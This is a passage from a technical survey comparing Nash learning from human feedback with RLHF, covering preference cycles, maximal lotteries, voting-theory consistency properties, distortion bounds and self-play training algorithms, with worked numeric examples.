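A policy that maximizes reward is therefore also a best reply, but to a fixed opponent, the source of the training data. The opponent is also fixed in *Identity Preference Optimization*, which uses no reward model. In their survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy trained this way has no guarantee against a stronger rival.

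Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium suits a divided population better, because it gives all three responses and each type of user favours one of them. They also argue that it is more stable. If the first group grows from just under a third of users to just over a third, the reward-maximising policy switches from always giving $y_1$ to always giving $y_2$, while the equilibrium hardly changes. This comparison omits the KL penalty, which makes the reward-maximising policy change more smoothly too. With an equal mix as the reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF gives $y_1$ about 67% of the time in this example, rather than 100%.

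The equilibrium probabilities are not proportional to the share of users who favour each response, which qualifies the claim about diversity. The response $y_3$ is the favourite of 38.3% of users but gets the lowest probability, while $y_2$, the favourite of only 23.3%, gets 0.383. In a cycle of three, each response's probability increases with the preference margin between the other two. The margin between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is the smallest, so $y_3$ gets the least.

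*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this contrast in a small experiment with real training. Copies of the two-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 were asked to name a favourite colour. The training data were 2,048 comparisons generated from three equally common kinds of voter, whose preferences for red, green and blue formed a cycle. The copy trained with the self-play algorithm of Swamy and colleagues named each colour about a third of the time. The copy trained with a reward model and PPO always named green, although the voters liked it no better than the other colours. The result shows that gradient training can find a mixed equilibrium, at least with one prompt and three one-word answers, which is far simpler than ordinary use.

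### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Few policies are exactly at equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how far off a policy is. The usual one is exploitability, the amount by which the best possible rival beats it:

$$\max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \tfrac12$$

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) defines the duality gap of a pair of policies as the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, meaning what each could gain by switching to its best reply. The gap is never negative, and *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) notes that it is zero only at an equilibrium. When one policy plays both sides, the gap is twice its exploitability, so a policy with a gap of 0.1 wins at least 45% of the time against any rival.

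For the three-response example, the gaps are:

| Policy | Best rival | Rival's win rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $y_1$ | Always $y_2$ | 61.7% | 0.233 |
| Always $y_2$ | Always $y_3$ | 69.2% | 0.383 |
| Always $y_3$ | Always $y_1$ | 69.2% | 0.383 |
| Equal mix | Always $y_1$ | 52.5% | 0.05 |
| Equilibrium | Any | 50% | 0 |

The policy that maximises the reward always gives $y_1$, which is the least exploitable of the single responses. But if training had started from the equal mix, maximising the reward would have raised the gap from 0.05 to 0.233.

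With three responses, finding the best rival means checking three numbers. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so searching for the best rival amounts to another training run. If the trained rival wins 55% of the time, the policy's exploitability is at least 5 percentage points, and it may be higher because a better rival may exist. Exploitability also depends only on win rates, so policies that behave very differently can have similar exploitability. If the judge were almost indifferent between all responses, for example, every policy's exploitability would be close to zero.

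### The game with a KL penalty

In practice developers add a KL penalty, as in RLHF. Munos and colleagues define the regularised payoff as

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty and the divergences are averages over prompts. Each player pays for its own distance from the reference policy and receives what the other pays, so the payoffs still add up to 1 and the game is still symmetric.

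Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, though the original game may have many. For example, if two responses tie with each other and beat everything else, any mixture of the two is an equilibrium of the original game. The penalty breaks such ties because, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, it makes the payoff strictly concave in the player's own policy. The average of two different policies therefore has a higher payoff than the average of their payoffs, so they can't both be best replies.

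The equilibrium also has a familiar form. At equilibrium, the policy is the best reply to itself. Finding the best reply to a fixed opponent under a KL penalty is the RLHF problem with a different reward, namely the response's win rate against that opponent. The exact solution of that problem, with $\tau$ in place of $\beta$, gives

$$\pi^*_\tau(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi^*_\tau \mid x)/\tau\big)$$

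The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation is a condition the equilibrium must satisfy, not a way to compute it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* identifies this equilibrium with the quantal response equilibrium, which the economists McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 for players who choose better moves more often but don't always choose the best one.

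With only two responses the condition has an exact solution. If people prefer A to B with probability $p$, the equilibrium multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by $e^{(p - 1/2)/\tau}$. Take $p = 0.7$ and a reference policy that gives the better response, A, only 10% of the time:

| $\tau$ | How often the equilibrium gives A | Win rate of a rival that always gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 67.6% |
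| 0.1 | 45% | 61.0% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 52.8% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 50.0% |

A strong penalty keeps the policy near the reference, and a rival with no penalty to pay can then beat it. Liu and colleagues object to regularised methods for this reason: their equilibrium loses the 50% guarantee. It doesn't lose all of it, though. At equilibrium the regularised payoff is at least ½ against any rival, which rearranges to

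$$P(\pi^*_\tau \succ \pi') \;\ge\; \tfrac12 - \tau\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

If a rival is at least as close to the reference policy as $\pi^*_\tau$ is, it wins at most half the time. A rival further away can win more often, but the bound limits how much more.

The penalty weakens the guarantee, but it keeps training near responses on which the judge is more likely to be accurate, or near a policy that the developers already consider safe. It also makes training more stable, and several of the solvers described later rely on the penalty. The duality gap becomes more informative too, because a policy with a gap of $g$ in the regularised game has a KL divergence from the equilibrium of at most $g/(2\tau)$. A small gap therefore implies behaviour similar to the equilibrium's, although the bound weakens as $\tau$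 shrinks and no longer applies when $\tau = 0$.

### When the game and the reward maximum agree

If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, the policy can be any distribution over responses, and there is no KL penalty, then the two methods have the same solution. The response with the highest score beats or ties every other, so always giving it wins at least half the time against any rival. Always giving it also maximises the reward, so the extra comparisons the game requires do not improve the solution.

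If any of the three conditions fails, they can differ. The cycle above violates the first, and Munos and colleagues construct a case that violates only the second. Three responses have Bradley-Terry scores of 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$, so $y_2$ is best, but the policy must give $y_1$ exactly twice as often as $y_2$. It can give only $y_3$, a blend of two thirds $y_1$ and one third $y_2$, or a mixture of $y_3$ and that blend. The blend has a higher average score than $y_3$, 0.73 against 0.69, yet $y_3$ beats the blend 50.5% of the time. The average score reflects the full size of $y_2$'s lead, whereas a win rate can't exceed 100% however large the lead is.

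The constraint is artificial, but a KL penalty works like a softer version of it and makes the methods differ even when the scores are perfect. With two responses, RLHF multiplies the reference odds of the better one by $\big(p/(1-p)\big)^{1/\beta}$, which has no upper limit as $p$ approaches 1. The game multiplies them by $e^{(p-1/2)/\tau}$, which cannot exceed $e^{1/(2\tau)}$. Setting $\beta = 4\tau$ makes the two factors nearly equal when $p$ is close to 1/2. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $p = 0.6$, RLHF multiplies the odds by 2.8 and the game by 2.7. At $p = 0.99$, the factors are about 97,500 for RLHF and 134 for the game.

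Capping the payoff could help or hurt. A reward model's extreme overconfidence about one response can do less damage when the payoff is a win rate. But a response that nearly everybody rejects keeps more of its original probability, unless the developers weaken the penalty. Any measured difference between regularised game training and RLHF may partly reflect this change of scale, and a comparison would have to tune both penalties to rule that out.

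### Where the solution comes from

The equilibrium comes from work on voting that is much older than language models. Germain Kreweras described it in a 1965 paper on combining people's rankings, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984 under the name "maximal lotteries". For each pair of options, the margin is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. These margins are the payoffs of a symmetric zero-sum game. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy of that game, meaning a random choice between options that no other random choice beats on average.

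Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the NLHF objective without a KL penalty has the same solution, provided that an indifferent person counts as half a vote for each side. With 1,000 users in the example above, $y_2$ has a margin of 233 over $y_1$, so its win rate is $\tfrac12 + 233/2000$, or 61.7%. Subtracting ½ from every win rate and rescaling gives the margins without changing the equilibrium. Comparison data meet the half-vote condition if indifferent raters choose at random, which is more plausible when the order of the responses is also random.

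Brandl, Brandt and Seedig state in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that the maximal lottery is almost always unique and that it involves no randomness exactly when one option beats every other in a majority vote. They cite simulations with up to 30 options in which the lottery gave positive probability to fewer than four on average. An equilibrium policy may therefore be less varied than the three-response example suggests. They think a lottery would be very controversial in a presidential election but more acceptable for small, recurring decisions, such as where colleagues have lunch. A language model that answers similar prompts many times a day is closer to the lunch case. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) considers maximal lotteries for ranking AI agents.

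Machine learning researchers reached the same solution through the dueling-bandits problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two actions and observes only which one wins. The standard example is a search engine that shows users a blend of two rankings and records which results they click. Most earlier work assumed that one action beats all the others. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) and proposed the von Neumann winner, which always exists because it may choose between actions at random. They extended it to cases where the best action depends on a context, such as the user's query, by treating each complete policy as a single option in a very large game.

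If the context is a prompt and the action is a response, their game is already the unregularised game of NLHF. Swamy and colleagues call the equilibrium strategy the "minimax winner" and also credit the voting theorists Simpson and Kramer. Munos and colleagues added a learned judge, the KL penalty and a way to approach the equilibrium with a language model, whose possible responses are too numerous to list.

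## What the equilibrium guarantees that a reward maximum does not

An equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival, but this is little direct evidence of how well it serves the people whose preferences the judge learned. Several teams have recently used voting theory to study more concrete questions about both NLHF and RLHF, such as whether each method picks the option that most people want and how badly it can serve them on average. Most of their theorems assume an exact judge, an exact solution and a KL penalty close to zero, so they describe each method's intended result, and a training run may fall well short of it.

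### Which preferences fit on a scale

No set of scores can reproduce a Condorcet cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025; a different team from COMAL's) prove that cycles are also the only obstacle if scores only have to be higher for whichever response the majority prefers in each pair. If there are no ties or cycles, majority preference puts the responses in a single order, and any scores that decrease from the most preferred response to the least will work.

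They also show that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle. A search for cycles therefore only has to check triples.

With three responses, cycles are uncommon. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the share of people who hold each of the six possible rankings, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. But 100 responses contain 161,700 triples, and a cycle in any of them means no reward model can match every majority preference.

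To say how fast the risk grows, Liu and colleagues use the Luce model of rankings. Each response $y_i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If at least three labelers rank $n$ responses independently, and all weights lie between two fixed positive numbers, then

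$$\text{Pr}(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that depend on the number of labelers and the range of the weights. As responses multiply, a cycle becomes nearly certain. Liu and colleagues conclude that RLHF will fail to represent human preferences.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't fully support this conclusion. In the Luce model, a labeler ranks $y_i$ above $y_j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley-Terry model with scores $\log \lambda_i$. A reward model could therefore represent the population's preferences exactly. The cycles appear only because a small panel is voting. If three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1, the population prefers the first to the second 67% of the time, the second to the third 67% and the first to the third 80%, so there is no cycle. Three labelers drawn from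 this population still produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, while a thousand practically never would. A judge or reward model trained on comparisons from many people estimates the population's probabilities. These probabilities can form a cycle only if people differ in a more organised way than the Luce model allows, as the three people with rotated rankings in the background section do.

The model also differs from real responses in two other ways. Because the weights stay within a fixed range, the worst of a million responses is never vastly worse than the best, which may be tolerable for a poem but not for an arithmetic problem. The model also assumes that responses are unrelated within each labeler's ranking, so a labeler who puts a joke first is no more likely to put its paraphrase second. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey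 of voting theory applied to preference training, point out that a language model's responses cluster around a few answers, with variations in wording or order, so a thousand samples may contain only a handful of real alternatives. The theorem is better evidence about small annotation panels than about people in general, and the measured cycle rates don't settle the matter either, because they come mostly from model judges.

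### Choosing what the majority prefers

A cycle among bad responses does no harm if the policy never gives them. It matters more whether there is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Such a response is called a Condorcet winning response, and a method is Condorcet consistent if it always gives that response when one exists.

The equilibrium passes this test, because any policy that sometimes gives another response loses to the winning response more than half the time. If there are no ties and no response beats all the others, Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is a mixture of at least three responses. A cycle alone does not guarantee a mixture. If three responses beat one another in a circle but a fourth beats all three, the equilibrium always gives the fourth.

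The reward maximum fails the test even without a cycle. In an example from the same paper, two of five labelers rank three responses $y_1, y_2, y_3$, and the other three rank them $y_3, y_1, y_2$. The win rates are:

| | against $y_1$ | against $y_2$ | against $y_3$ | average against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | – | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| $y_2$ | 0% | – | 40% | 20% |
| $y_3$ | 60% | 60% | – | 60% |

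The equilibrium always gives $y_3$, which beats both other responses. With evenly sampled pairs, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate, as the previous section explained. Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda rule. The reward maximum therefore always gives $y_1$.

A simple change to the data removes this particular difference. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take a majority vote over the labels for each pair and discard the percentages before fitting the reward model. The model then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. In the example, $y_3$ wins two contests and $y_1$ wins one. A Condorcet winning response always wins the most contests, so the reward maximum is also Condorcet consistent, provided the data cover all pairs evenly. This method requires several labels for every pair.

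When no response beats all the others, the natural substitute for a single winner is the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. A method is Smith consistent if it gives only responses from this set. Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is Smith consistent when there are no ties, although it may leave out some members. In their four-response example, $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$ and $y_4$, $y_3$ beats $y_1$ and $y_4$, and $y_4$ beats $y_1$, each in two-thirds of comparisons. All four belong to the Smith set, but the equilibrium gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ a third of the time each and never gives $y_4$, which would win only 44% of its comparisons against that mixture.

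The equilibrium should mix more often as the number of responses $n$ grows, because a Condorcet winning response becomes less likely to exist. Under the Luce model with bounded weights and $m \ge 3$ labelers, the probability that one exists shrinks like $n^{1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $\lceil m/2\rceil$ is $m/2$ rounded up. This rate is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for three labelers and $n^{-2/3}$ for five. The result holds even if one response has a much larger weight than the rest, as long as the ratio stays fixed while $n$ grows. Liu and colleagues see this as favorable to diversity, but the result again describes a small panel, and $n$ may have to be very large before it applies. With three labelers and equal weights, their explicit upper bound on the probability drops below 1 only at around $10^{30}$ responses, though their simulations follow the predicted rate.

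### Which payoffs keep these properties

The game doesn't have to use win probabilities as payoffs. Shi and colleagues replace each probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ with $\Psi(P(y \succ y' \mid x))$, where $\Psi$ is any function from probabilities to numbers, and work out which choices of $\Psi$ preserve which properties. They assume no ties and no KL penalty. The game is Condorcet consistent if and only if

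$$\Psi(t) \ge \Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } t \ge \tfrac12, \qquad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } t < \tfrac12$$

so a win must never pay less than a tie, and a loss must always pay less. For Smith consistency, if $\Psi$ is continuous at ½, gains and losses must also balance:

$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\,\Psi(\tfrac12)$$

The log-odds payoff $\Psi(t) = \log\big(t/(1-t)\big)$ meets both conditions. Under the Bradley-Terry model it equals the difference between two scores, so the game becomes ordinary reward maximisation. For preferences that do not fit that model, it gives a Smith-consistent version of RLHF. The guarantees therefore depend on a balanced contest between pairs of responses and do not require raw win probabilities as the payoff.

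A judge with position bias can upset that balance. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time, and a fourth wins 49% of the time against each of them. The judge reports the close contests and the 10% losses correctly, but when the first player's response should win 90% of the time, it reports only 70%. Against an equal mix of the three, any one of them then scores an average of $(0.5 + 0.7 + 0.1)/3 = 0.43$, while the fourth scores 0.49. In equilibrium, the first player always gives the fourth response, although a majority prefers each of the other three to it. Shi and colleagues warn that several judges in use, including the one in the original NLHF work, don't guarantee the balance. Averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders of the responses restores it.

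A reward model can rank two responses wrongly even when every annotator agrees on which is better. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues about reward models that compute a score as a weighted sum of fixed features. For some sets of responses, the best fit scores $y'$ above $y$ although every annotator prefers $y$. This can happen because the same weights apply to every comparison, so getting a unanimous pair wrong can improve the fit on others. With an exact judge and people whose rankings are consistent, the equilibrium never gives $y'$, because $y$ does at least as well as $y'$ against every response and strictly better against $y'$ itself. This comparison somewhat favors the game, since a judge limited to the same features might also misjudge the pair.

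Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a broader argument for the equilibrium, that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting system that satisfies Arrow's axioms. Kenneth Arrow showed that no ordinary voting rule can satisfy these conditions together.

Near-duplicates are a weak point for both methods. Adding paraphrases of one answer to the comparison data can change the Bradley-Terry scores of all the other answers. An exact copy of a response doesn't disturb a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can, however close it is. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer $z$ to $y$, so the equilibrium always gives $z$. If a paraphrase of $y$ with one clumsy word removed beats both $z$ and $y$ by the same margin, adding it switches the equilibrium entirely to the paraphrase. Reward models can be partially repaired by giving less weight to responses from crowded regions, but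 somebody has to define how similar two responses are.

### Matching how people divide

If 51% of people prefer A to B, both methods give A every time once the KL penalty is gone. A different ideal, called preference matching, would have the policy give A 51% of the time and B 49%. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the matching policy gives each response with probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

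This matching suits requests for opinions, but on a factual question where one person in ten prefers a wrong answer, it would give the wrong answer one time in ten.

Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff satisfying three conditions can make the matching policy the game's only equilibrium for every target. The payoff for two different responses must be a smooth function of the ratio between their target probabilities, since that ratio is all one can learn from comparing two responses. The payoff for two identical responses must be a constant. Neither the function nor the constant may depend on the number of possible responses.

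The proof starts from the fact that, when a unique equilibrium uses every response, the matching policy must get the same payoff whichever single response the opponent gives. These payoffs must stay equal when a little probability in the target shifts from one response to another, and this must hold for every possible target. No smooth function of the ratios can satisfy this condition and still leave the target as the only equilibrium.

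The impossibility holds only when the payoff cannot depend on the number of responses, $n$. If it can, we can set the payoff of $y_i$ against a different response $y_j$ to $-\pi^*_j/\pi^*_i$, and the payoff of any response against itself to $n-1$. Against any $y_j$, each of the other $n-1$ responses then contributes $-\pi^*_j$ to the matching policy's expected payoff, and $y_j$ itself contributes $(n-1)\pi^*_j$, so the total is exactly zero. For a language model, $n$ is enormous and unknown, so this construction has no practical use.

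Reward methods have an advantage here if the Bradley-Terry model is right. The exact solution of the RLHF objective is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that treats all responses alike, it is the matching policy. The game with a KL penalty can come close to that policy only by coincidence. With the same reference policy and $\tau = 0.1$, it produces a response 52.5% of the time when 51% of people prefer it, but 98% of the time when 90% do.

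### Average satisfaction

Condorcet consistency counts heads. Another standard is how much people benefit on average, and here the equilibrium has its clearest theoretical advantage. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, suppose that each user gets some utility between 0 and 1 from each response. A method's distortion is

$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

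in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method might deliver only half of what was possible.

Users reveal their utilities only through noisy comparisons. A user with utilities $u(y)$ and $u(y')$ prefers $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$. Here $\beta$ measures how decisively people choose and is unrelated to the KL coefficient of RLHF. If a user would pick the worst response over the best 1% of the time, then $\beta = \log 99 \approx 4.6$. Each user follows a Bradley-Terry model, but the users differ, so their pooled preferences need not follow one.

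The results below assume unlimited comparisons. Here $o(1)$ is a quantity that vanishes as $\beta$ grows, $O(\beta^2)$ grows no faster than a multiple of $\beta^2$, and $e^{\Omega(\beta)}$ grows at least exponentially in $\beta$.

| Setting | NLHF | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No KL constraint | $(\tfrac12+o(1))\beta$ | at least $(1-o(1))\beta$, at most $O(\beta^2)$ |
| KL constraint, the two responses in each pair drawn independently | $(\tfrac12+o(1))\beta$ | $e^{\Omega(\beta)}$ in some cases |
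| KL constraint, the two responses drawn jointly | $(\tfrac12+o(1))\beta$ | no limit |

DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. The distortion of NLHF is exactly $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$, which is 2.34 for $\beta = 4.6$, so the equilibrium policy achieves at least 43% of the best achievable average. For $\beta = 1$ the distortion is 1.08. It is lower when users are indecisive because how often they choose one response over another shows how much they care.

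No method can avoid some loss, because different populations can produce identical comparisons. Suppose $\beta = 4.6$ and 19% of users get utility 1 from response $a$ and 0 from any other. The remaining 81% get 0 from $a$ and 0.1 from each of the others. The first group almost always picks $a$, and the second picks against it only 61% of the time, so overall $a$ wins half of its comparisons. All the other pairs split evenly too, so no number of comparisons can identify $a$ as the best response, even though its average utility is 0.19 and that of the others is 0.08.

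This argument assumes one comparison per user. With several comparisons from each user, a method could detect that some users always pick $a$. Gölz and colleagues show that neither NLHF nor RLHF benefits from the extra comparisons in the worst case, because both discard who made which choice.

The proof that NLHF reaches the best possible value is short. For any two responses, the average win rate satisfies

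$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,U(y) - \big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)\,U(y')$$

where $U$ is average utility. The inequality replaces the curved logistic function with straight lines, which can pass from individuals to averages. Now let the opponent be the policy with the highest average utility. The equilibrium wins at least half the time against it, as against every rival, so the left side is at least zero. Rearranging gives a ratio of utilities no larger than $\tfrac{\beta}{4}/(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)$, which equals the value above. The reward maximum has no such guarantee against the best policy. It only does well against the average response in the training data, so the corresponding proof has to use the inequality twice, and the bound is the square.

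With a KL constraint, RLHF's result depends critically on where the comparisons come from. A version of the construction by Gölz and colleagues has three responses and $\beta = 10$. One user in 5,000 values only $b$, at 1. Everybody else values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0. Nearly all comparisons are against $c$, which almost always wins, but the few users who value $b$ give it slightly more wins than $a$, so $b$ gets the higher score. The reference policy gives $a$ and $b$ equally often and hardly ever gives $c$, and the constraint prevents the trained policy from moving to $c$. RLHF therefore picks $b$ over $a$, although 73% of users prefer $a$ and $a$'s average utility is 500 times higher. NLHF compares $a$ and $b$ directly and picks $a$.

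The failure occurs only if $c$ is more than 20,000 times as common as $a$ or $b$ in the comparisons while the reference policy almost never gives it. In the standard recipe, the SFT model writes the responses that people compare and also serves as the reference policy, which rules out this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when one model fills both roles. The failure is more of a concern for teams that train on comparisons of other models' responses, as many users of DPO do. A smaller worst-case loss also doesn't make NLHF better for a typical population.

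The guarantee for the constrained version of NLHF is also weaker than the table might suggest. Both players must stay within the same distance of the reference policy, and the benchmark is the best policy within that distance. If the reference policy is poor and the constraint is tight, the resulting policy can be close to optimal by this measure and still be poor.

### Bare majorities and weak preferences

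One objection to the equilibrium is that it can ignore the minority. If more than half of people share a favourite response, that response is a Condorcet winner, and without a KL penalty the policy always gives it. Liu and colleagues describe NLHF as preserving minority preferences, but their theorem protects minorities only when no response beats all the others. In their example with five labelers, the equilibrium always gives two of them their last choice, while the reward maximum gives $y_1$, which is everybody's first or second choice. Borda's rule tends to favour such compromises, and its critics complain that it ranks bland responses above distinctive ones.

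Which outcome is better depends on how strongly people feel, and a single comparison doesn't measure that. Suppose the three labelers in the majority value $y_3$ at 1, $y_1$ at 0.9 and $y_2$ at 0, while the other two value $y_1$ at 1, $y_2$ at 0.5 and $y_3$ at 0. Then $y_1$ has an average utility of 0.94 and $y_3$ only 0.60. If everyone always picks the response they value more, $y_3$ wins 60% of its comparisons with $y_1$, and the equilibrium is $y_3$ despite its lower average utility.

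Noise in people's choices can keep the equilibrium from selecting $y_3$. With $\beta = 10$, each member of the majority picks $y_3$ over $y_1$ only 73% of the time, because the two seem nearly equal to them, while the minority almost always picks $y_1$. Overall, $y_3$ wins only 44% of comparisons with $y_1$, so the equilibrium gives $y_1$. The objection is therefore strongest when people choose consistently between responses they value almost equally. This happens when $\beta$ is very large, where the distortion guarantee is also weak.

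Both methods would benefit from more data from each person. A single comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split into halves with strong, opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person are enough to recover the different types of people in the population, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. A developer could then maximise any measure of welfare, including ones that favour a broadly approved response over a divisive one with the same average. The time a person takes to choose also gives some information about how strong their preference is. Methods that use such data would have to go beyond the standard game, whose payoffs depend only on pooled win rates.

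### When the judge and the solution are approximate

Condorcet and Smith consistency can fail abruptly, because a tiny error in the judge can reverse a close majority. The guarantee about average utility weakens more gradually. Suppose the judge is wrong by at most $\delta$ on every pair, and the trained policy wins at least $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ of the time against any rival according to that judge. By people's real preferences, it then wins at least $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon - \delta$. Putting this into the proof above gives

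$$U(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{U_{\text{best}}}{D} - \frac{4(\varepsilon+\delta)}{\beta}$$

where $D$ is the distortion of exact NLHF. With $\beta = 4.6$ and errors of 5 percentage points each, the loss is at most 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1. If the best policy has an average utility of 0.5, the guarantee falls from 0.21 to 0.13.

Even this assumes that the judge is fairly accurate on every pair of responses that might be played. Gölz and colleagues have a version of their theorem for limited data, but its error term grows as the rarest response appears less often in the comparisons, and they treat each prompt separately. A real judge has to generalise to prompts and responses that nobody compared. The other quantity, $\varepsilon$, depends on how close training comes to the equilibrium.

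## Algorithms that approach the equilibrium

Nobody can calculate a language model's equilibrium directly, so training has to approach it in steps. At each step the current policy plays against an opponent, and the algorithms differ mainly in which opponent they use.

Most of them share one update rule. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, and writing $\rho_t$ for the opponent at step $t$, the next policy is

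$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y) = (1-\eta\tau)\log \pi_t(y) + \eta\tau \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \eta\, P(y \succ \rho_t) + c$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and $c$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Responses that often beat the opponent gain probability, while the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy.

### A fixed opponent

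Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) never changes the opponent. It can therefore take one large step with $\eta\tau = 1$, in which the old policy drops out of the formula and only the reference remains:

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \succ \rho)/\tau\big)$$

This is the best reply to $\rho$ under the penalty, but it may be a poor reply to other opponents. In the three-response example with a cycle, if the opponent and the reference are both the equal mix, IPO's policy moves towards always giving $y_1$ as $\tau$ shrinks. Like the policy that maximizes reward, it becomes easier to beat than the equal mix it started from.

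One possible fix is to make the new policy the opponent and repeat. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024, a different team from the vector judge's) point out in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* that this greedy scheme is unstable, because each best reply can be far from the previous policy. Without a penalty, the policy in the example cycles forever from always giving $y_1$ to always giving $y_2$, then always $y_3$, and back to $y_1$.

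Fictitious play is an old method in which each new policy is the best response to an equal mixture of all past policies. Munos and colleagues note that this mixture converges to the equilibrium in constant-sum games. With language models, however, the method requires storing every past model and sampling from all of them to estimate win rates.

### The current policy as its own opponent

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), the algorithm of Swamy and colleagues, uses the current policy as the opponent but takes small steps. For a single prompt and no KL penalty it reduces to a classical method called multiplicative weights:

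$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

The classical theory has two learners that update against each other, but Swamy and colleagues show that one is enough. Suppose both learners start from the same policy and use the same algorithm. If the judge is antisymmetric, both face the same win rates and make the same update, so they remain identical at every step and a single model can replace both. This halves the memory and avoids the instability of training two networks against each other.

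One step of the update can move a response's probability away from its equilibrium value, as the three-response example shows. Against the equal mix, $y_1$ wins 52.5% of the time, $y_2$ 47.5% and $y_3$ 50%. With $\eta = 4$, the update multiplies their probabilities by $e^{2.1}$, $e^{1.9}$ and $e^{2.0}$, and rescaling gives the policy $(0.367, 0.301, 0.332)$. The equilibrium is $(0.383, 0.383, 0.233)$, so the probability of $y_2$ should have risen from one third. It fell because $y_2$ does badly against the equal mix, and being a good reply to $y_1$ helps it only once $y_1$ is common.

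If the updates continue with the same step size, the policy circles:

| Updates | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 52.9% |
| 6 | 0.542 | 0.295 | 0.163 | 53.2% |
| 13 | 0.234 | 0.605 | 0.161 | 57.1% |
| 19 | 0.258 | 0.202 | 0.541 | 58.0% |
| 25 | 0.778 | 0.145 | 0.077 | 57.6% |
| Average of the first 20 policies | 0.352 | 0.393 | 0.255 | 50.8% |

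First $y_1$ becomes common, which favours $y_2$, then $y_3$, then $y_1$ again, and $y_1$ peaks higher the second time. The circles must widen in a game like this, whose equilibrium $\pi^*$ uses every response. Such an equilibrium wins exactly half the time against any policy, and this makes the change in KL divergence easy to calculate:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) = \log \sum_y \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta[P(y \succ \pi_t) - 1/2]}$$

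The exponent averages zero under $\pi_t$, so the sum is at least 1 and its logarithm is never negative. In the first step the divergence rises from 0.024 to 0.027. A smaller step size makes the circles widen more slowly but doesn't bring the policy closer to the equilibrium.

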